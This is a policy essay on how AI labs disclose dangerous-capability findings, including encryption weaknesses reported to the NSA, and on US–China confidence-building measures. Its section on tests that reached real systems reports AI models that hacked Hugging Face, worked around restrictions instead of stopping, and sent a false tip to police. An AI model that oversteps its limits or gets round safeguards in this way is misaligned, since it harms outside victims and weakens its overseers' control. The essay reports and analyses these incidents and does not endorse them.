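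A shortage of people probably explains the other 32,879 findings, though a suspicious reader could call them a stockpile. The six outside firms that Anthropic pays to check findings had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94.2% of them to be real. Volunteers maintain much open-source software and can deal with only so many reports at once. VulnCheck, a security company that has tracked the project since April, complains instead in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that many of the reports are of little use. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for moving data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity.

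VulnCheck also found only 217 repairs marked in the ledger, far fewer than the dashboard's total. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, thinks that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures, and adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. If Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs a flaw in its own products, the repair does not appear in the ledger. For a rival, this is the larger gap, since government offices around the world use those products and American companies learn of the flaws first.

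### The cryptography statement

In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other improved attacks on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither affected any system in use, so publishing the details was fairly safe. Anthropic and OpenAI handled their next discoveries very differently.

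VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that in private talks under way since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The public learned of the discoveries in the first week of December.

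| Date | Who spoke | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | Published a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, which turned out to be a separate matter |
| 2 December | Three US agencies, including the NSA | AI companies had reported discoveries that affect some encryption in use, with no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 2 December | The NSA alone | The most sensitive US networks should "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers |
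| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | The discovery was new and valid |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models |

In the joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the purpose of such testing is to learn what a model can do before its release and to give defenders time to act.

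The British agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse saw no immediate threat, kept Britain's 2030 deadline for moving the most important systems to new encryption, and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. He did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". That may reassure ordinary bank customers, but an official in Moscow or Beijing would notice that it leaves states as the likely users.

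Elsewhere the reaction was confused. The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026) took its headline from the NSA's own words on the day the agency joined the calmer statement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in security companies soared. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) called the disclosure "messy and confusing" and described how dire speculation had filled the gaps in it. *Все обсуждали Anthropic, а спецслужбы молчали о другом* (Antipov, 2026), on the Russian site SecurityLab, stressed that the intelligence services had confirmed the discovery but would not say which ciphers were at risk.

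The companies did face a harder problem than with Firefox. A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics has no single owner and nobody can repair it, so everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it. That takes years, and a full public report would have shown attackers how to exploit the weakness in the meantime.

Yet telling only the home government, and leaving it to tell its ally, looks worse for encryption flaws than for almost any other kind. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, and GCHQ, the parent agency of Britain's NCSC, does the same for Britain. Spy agencies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have the means, so a new algorithm doesn't protect messages already collected. Without the discovery dates, a rival cannot tell how long the NSA knew about the weaknesses before it warned anyone. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased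 models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release, which will strengthen the impression that the companies and the agency work together.

History gives readers some grounds for suspicion, but also shows that suspicion can be wrong. In the 1970s the NSA helped IBM design the DES cipher and kept the reasons for some of its features secret. Many cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 academics rediscovered an attack that an IBM designer, Don Coppersmith, later confirmed the team had known about all along. The secret features had strengthened the cipher against it, but the NSA had also favoured a shorter key, which made DES easier to break by trying every possible key. In 2013 newspapers reported from leaked documents that the agency had deliberately weakened a later standard for generating random numbers.

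The promise of faster migration is better evidence of a protective purpose. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, and they urge everyone else to move too. Chinese and Russian organisations can follow the same advice, and each one that does leaves the NSA with less to read. An agency interested only in exploiting the weaknesses would have kept quiet. The public warning therefore made the protective purpose clearer, although the months of private notice gave reason to doubt it.

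### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a smaller model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

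These accidents are hard to tell from attacks because in both cases the victim sees an intruder whose traffic leads back to an American AI company. The known victims include an American company and American public bodies, which suggests carelessness rather than a campaign against foreigners. If the next victim is a power company in China, officials there will not have that reassurance. They may also suspect that "the test escaped" is an excuse, and a government that wanted to use an AI model for spying could indeed use it as one.

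An honest laboratory can distinguish itself from that government by telling the victim quickly, before the victim finds the intrusion, and handing over the full record of what the model did. A spy who did this would lose the access and reveal the methods. Telling only the home government would make the laboratory look more like a spy, because it would give officials a way into a foreign network without the owner's knowledge. Anthropic's suspension of internet access also helps its case, since it made the company's own testing less realistic and would be an odd choice for anyone collecting ways into other people's systems. The two-month delay in Philadelphia weakens that case, even though the most likely cause is that nobody noticed.

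Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission, which can demand documents and fine AI companies, planned to open formal investigations into both companies as soon as that month, after asking how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts such testing as research. If they are right, the companies could escape a fine but would lose a chance to have someone other than the US government examine their explanation. A Brazilian or Indian official would find the Commission more believable than an American agency, particularly if the Commission published what the logs showed. The Chinese government might still discount the findings, and it would need a direct way to hear about accidents that affect Chinese systems.

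### Should a laboratory tell its own government first?

A laboratory has the strongest case for telling its own government first when the flaw is severe and nobody can repair it quickly. The government is responsible for the country's most important systems and can check the finding. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills to test top models and handle an encryption crisis. American intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the work and use it to make its own progress.

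Notifying more parties raises the risk of a leak. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five recipients and about 87% with 200. Some recipients could also use the secret themselves. Warning Chinese state security about a flaw in American software would give a rival spy agency an exploit, and American law might forbid the warning.

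Supporters of equal notice can reply that hospitals and power stations everywhere run the same software, and that their patients and customers don't deserve a later warning. Secrecy may also gain less time than officials hope. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), researchers in Finland and China reported on 30 November that Chinese AI models had helped them find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. The companies also argue in their joint statement that laboratories outside America are doing this research. If others are close behind, a head start for the NSA does little to protect foreigners and gives them good reason to be suspicious.

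For ordinary software, equal notice is the better rule, as long as it means treating owners equally and not alerting every spy agency. The laboratory should tell whoever can repair the flaw, in whatever country, and give no government the details earlier. A government that runs the software can get the warning when other large users do. If the owner is a Chinese company, the laboratory may have to accept that Chinese law requires the company to pass the report to a ministry. The laboratory can limit the damage by including a repair and setting a short deadline. The policy should state any exception for governments in advance, so that outsiders do not have to guess.

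Weaknesses in widely used encryption justify an exception, because there is no owner to tell. Even then, the laboratory could ask the government to bring in the civilian agency that sets encryption standards and a few independent cryptographers from other countries, so that code-breakers are not the only experts who know. It should press for an early public warning that names the algorithms people need to replace. Naming them would show attackers where to look, but withholding the names would leave defenders unsure which systems to replace first.

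The companies could make their missing dates less suspicious without revealing them yet. They could publish a hash of a record showing when they made each discovery and when they told each government, and promise to release the record by a fixed date. A rival would have to wait to read the record and could not be sure it was complete. But officials tempted to keep a weakness for their own use would know that the length of the delay would eventually become public.

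## What can governments do that laboratories cannot?

Only governments can promise how they will use AI models on classified networks, set up official warning lines, or agree on rules with each other. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. Most of the other measures that might reassure a rival about dangerous-capability tests are only proposals.

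### How close are the laboratories to their armed forces?

The leading US laboratories have become military suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). On 1 May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), agreed to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026, *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic*). In August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to a portal where staff already used Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

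Outsiders know little about the limits in the Defense Department's AI contracts. Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". Some details came out only because The Intercept, a news site, sued for them. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes records in which the military sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

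An army could want a model that rarely refuses because a commercial chatbot might decline ordinary questions about artillery. But such a model is close to a test version with its safeguards off, and a foreign analyst might suspect that the two are the same.

Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon are much worse. The company would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Axios's *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a senior official said negotiating over individual uses was unworkable. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a national security risk under two laws.

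In August, a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority was concerned that "overly constrained" models might shut down during an operation (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). By then, the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*) and expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

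Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so its refusal is credible evidence that it does not simply do what its government wants. But neither of the two uses it refused involves biological weapons or breaking into foreign computers, and a promise not to spy on Americans does not protect people in China. Other companies have also seen how much business a refusal can cost them, so foreign officials may now give less weight to any company's promise to restrict military use. A company cannot fix that by itself.

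American officials have similar doubts about Chinese laboratories. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the AI company Zhipu on its export blacklist, saying it had helped modernise China's military, which Zhipu disputed. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle powered by DeepSeek's AI. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the vehicle does not prove that DeepSeek helped. But a Chinese laboratory that objected to military work would find it much harder than Anthropic to fight its government in open court.

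### Can a company keep its tests apart from military work?

Accountants faced a related problem after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the listed American companies they audit. An AI company with military customers could adopt comparable rules:

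- People who run dangerous-capability tests do no defence work, and wait a year before moving to a team that does.
- Military and intelligence customers do not pay for the company's tests.
- The head of testing reports to whoever decides on safeguards, not to the executive who sells to governments.
- Test versions and military versions have separate files, keys and lists of users, with nobody on both lists.

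Inspectors could use payroll, invoices and access records to check compliance with all four rules. The rules would make it harder to use a test to serve a military customer unnoticed, and staff who saw this happen would have a clear breach to report.

A laboratory's internal rules would not keep what it learns from dangerous-capability tests separate from its military work. The test version and the military version come from the same underlying model, so a finding that the model is good at virology also describes what the military has bought. The Pentagon could also run its own tests on its copy, and the laboratory's rules would not apply to those tests.

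The US government could publish the contract clauses that forbid use for biological or chemical weapons, and order its offensive units not to request unpublished test results. Soviet officials did not believe Nixon when he renounced biological weapons, so an order alone would persuade few rivals. Published clauses are somewhat better evidence because contractors and their lawyers would know if the government ignored them. A similar promise about hacking would not be believable, because the United States openly conducts offensive cyber operations.

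### Would it help to announce tests in advance?

Rival governments have long used confidence-building measures short of treaties. In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university research group, held a workshop on which of these measures might suit AI. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), list six: crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, publishing system cards, marking AI-generated content, joint red-teaming and crisis exercises, and sharing datasets and evaluations. Companies can do several of these themselves, but hotlines need governments, and so would exercises between rival states.

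Advance notice has worked well for missile tests. Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and target area of long-range missile tests. This arrangement has lasted better than more ambitious ones. Russia halted inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, as Wasil and colleagues recount, but it said it would keep sending launch notices.

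Governments could give similar notice of a laboratory trial with living material, or of a project to make a model as dangerous as possible. The notice would reveal the date, the purpose and the body responsible, but no results. Competitors might also learn from it that a new model was nearly ready.

Notices of AI tests would be harder to check than notices of missile launches. Satellites and radar can detect a launch, so a government that fails to announce one gets caught. Outsiders would not see an unannounced AI test, so a state with a secret programme could announce its harmless tests and conceal the rest.

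Advance notice would be more useful for hacking tests that might reach the open internet, because outsiders can see the effects. A laboratory could register its test dates and network addresses with its government, which would pass them to computer emergency response teams abroad. A Chinese power company that noticed an intruder from one of those addresses would then know whom to call. The company still could not be sure the intrusion was an accident, but it could demand an explanation within the hour.

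### The channel for AI incidents

The model for crisis communication is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. A hotline only works if someone answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

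The White House and the Chinese government announced the AI channel on 25 and 26 September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The two governments promise a channel for incidents and a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with a further exchange in November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

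In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest either government has come to the subject of dangerous-capability tests, and the comparison would be a natural place to discuss what the tests are for.

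Bessent gave no start date for the channel and did not explain how officials would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

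Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even a firm agreement would not reassure anyone about testing, because a human is still making the decisions when a weapons scientist asks a model for help.

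After an accident during a test, a useful alert would give the time, the systems affected, what the model did, whether it has stopped, and the name of an engineer who can answer questions. The sender would have to admit a mistake and might reveal how its model got out. A spy agency would struggle to fake such alerts for long, because the victim could check them against its own logs.

A government can pass on only what it knows, and the company will usually know about an accident first. Anthropic took two months to detect and report its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The channel would therefore need a domestic law requiring laboratories to report any intrusion into foreign systems within a day or so of finding it. Without that law, the US government might first hear of an accident from the Chinese government.

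### Agreeing on what counts as defensive

In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the promise defined what it banned by purpose, so it did not cover ordinary spying. Security companies saw Chinese commercial hacking fall for a time, although by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

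A definition of defensive evaluation could work in a similar way. Governments might agree that a test is defensive if the tester:

- writes down beforehand which safeguard or repair depends on the result;
- makes no working biological or chemical weapon;
- gives the detailed results only to people who need them for that decision;
- destroys the dangerous products afterwards, or records why it is keeping them.

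Agreeing on this would expose no secrets. It would also give accusers something specific to cite, whereas now anyone can call any test offensive.

Negotiators would argue over the exceptions to the definition. If it exempted work for national security, it would exempt the tests that rivals worry about most. A strict definition could rule out legitimate tests by weapons specialists, and each side would be tempted to draft the definition to suit its own practices. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, recalls that China used to propose limits in conventional arms talks that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones.

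### Testing the same model in two countries

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure the yield, and the United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists bring instruments to one of its test sites and measure a nuclear explosion. This Joint Verification Experiment helped settle the argument about methods, and the treaty came into force two years later.

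Rivals could begin with AI in a similar way, by checking whether their tests measure the same thing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether cooperation would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. It identifies verification methods and shared protocols as suitable areas. Writing hard questions about pathogens together would carry all three risks, because each side would learn what the other's experts know.

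An open-weight model would be the safest place to start. American and Chinese institutes could download the same file, confirm with a hash that the copies match, and run the same harmless test separately. They would publish their results on the same day and try to explain any difference. Neither would reveal a secret model, and neither could substitute a weaker one unnoticed, since anyone could repeat the test.

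Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, gives a political reason to begin with open models. They could help terrorists attack any country, so the American and Chinese governments both have an interest in knowing what these models can do. Goldsmith proposes that the United States seek common standards with China for screening orders for dangerous biological agents, and remain willing to exchange intelligence on misuse.

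Such a test would show that the two institutes can measure a model honestly, but not what either government does with its best secret models. A parallel test of those models would be much more informative, but each side could submit an older version or hold back its best elicitation methods. The rival evaluators whom NTI and Concordia AI bring together could prepare the protocol, though only governments could bring in their classified testers.

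### Adding AI to the treaty forms

Governments could partly address the problem through a form that already exists. BWC members describe their biodefence programmes every year, including the outside contractors. A government could add the AI tests it has paid for, listing the models, the contractors, what the tests were meant to protect against, and who received the results. Members have expanded their reporting before, adding a form on past weapons programmes in 1991.

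Any government could attach such a page now, without waiting for the treaty's Working Group. The page would reveal official interest in particular threats, and Russia might quote it as evidence of a weapons programme. A larger weakness is that tests companies run for themselves are not part of a national biodefence programme, so the page would leave out most of the activity unless governments agreed to include private tests.

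US President Trump made a more ambitious proposal at the United Nations in September 2025, when he promised to lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, welcomed the opportunity. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that AI could search genetic data for signs of suspicious engineering.

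American officials took the idea to Geneva that December, but a year later BWC members had still not agreed to any such system. An AI system would also need considerable knowledge of weapons to recognise weapons work, and its developers would have to test that knowledge. If the system were American, other members might see the tests as another reason for suspicion, which is the problem the proposal is supposed to solve.

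### Is any agreement realistic?

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) describes the calls for an international agreement as "disconnected from reality". He sets three conditions for an agreement. First, the parties must see the same danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis. Second, they must agree that it needs action, and he thinks China and Russia are unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously. Third, there must be few participants, because each extra one makes agreement harder. Lewis would keep the talks out of the United Nations and would not let companies take part as equals. He also warns that China might negotiate mainly to slow American progress.

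Lewis adds that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI does not change this. But he counts only two uses, in a salad bar and a subway car, and omits Japan's plague-infested fleas and the anthrax letters of 2001. He also describes how the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998 after misleading evidence linked it to weapons, though the suspicion concerned nerve agent, not biological weapons. Lewis uses this to show that verification is hard, but it also shows that a wrong guess about a dual-use site can lead to a military attack, which is a reason to want more reassurance.

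His case against a binding limit on AI is strong, because the United States and China are racing to improve their models and neither could easily check whether the other had stopped. Bessent's speech fits this view, as does Trump's remark in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Udinmwen notes that the US government was tightening restrictions on Chinese companies even as the two presidents talked.

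Most of these objections don't apply to the smaller measures. Nobody has to slow down to report an accident or test an open model, so China would gain little by using these measures to hold America back. The incident channel has only two participants, which meets the third condition. It appeared less than a month after Lewis described China as unwilling to talk, though a promise to talk is not yet the serious discussion he had in mind. Companies would have to be involved because they hold the logs and run most of the tests, but they could advise the negotiators without negotiating as equals.

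It is harder to judge whether the two governments see the same danger. Each may worry less about a shared accident or a terrorist than about the other's use of AI, and NTI's Paxton expects that rivalry to affect how China interprets everything else. Governments that distrust each other have still found it worthwhile to avoid accidents. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an AI crisis. The officials who staff the channel could start with a monthly call and a practice alert about a fictional model escape, so that they have used the line before they need it to explain why an American model is inside a Chinese power station.
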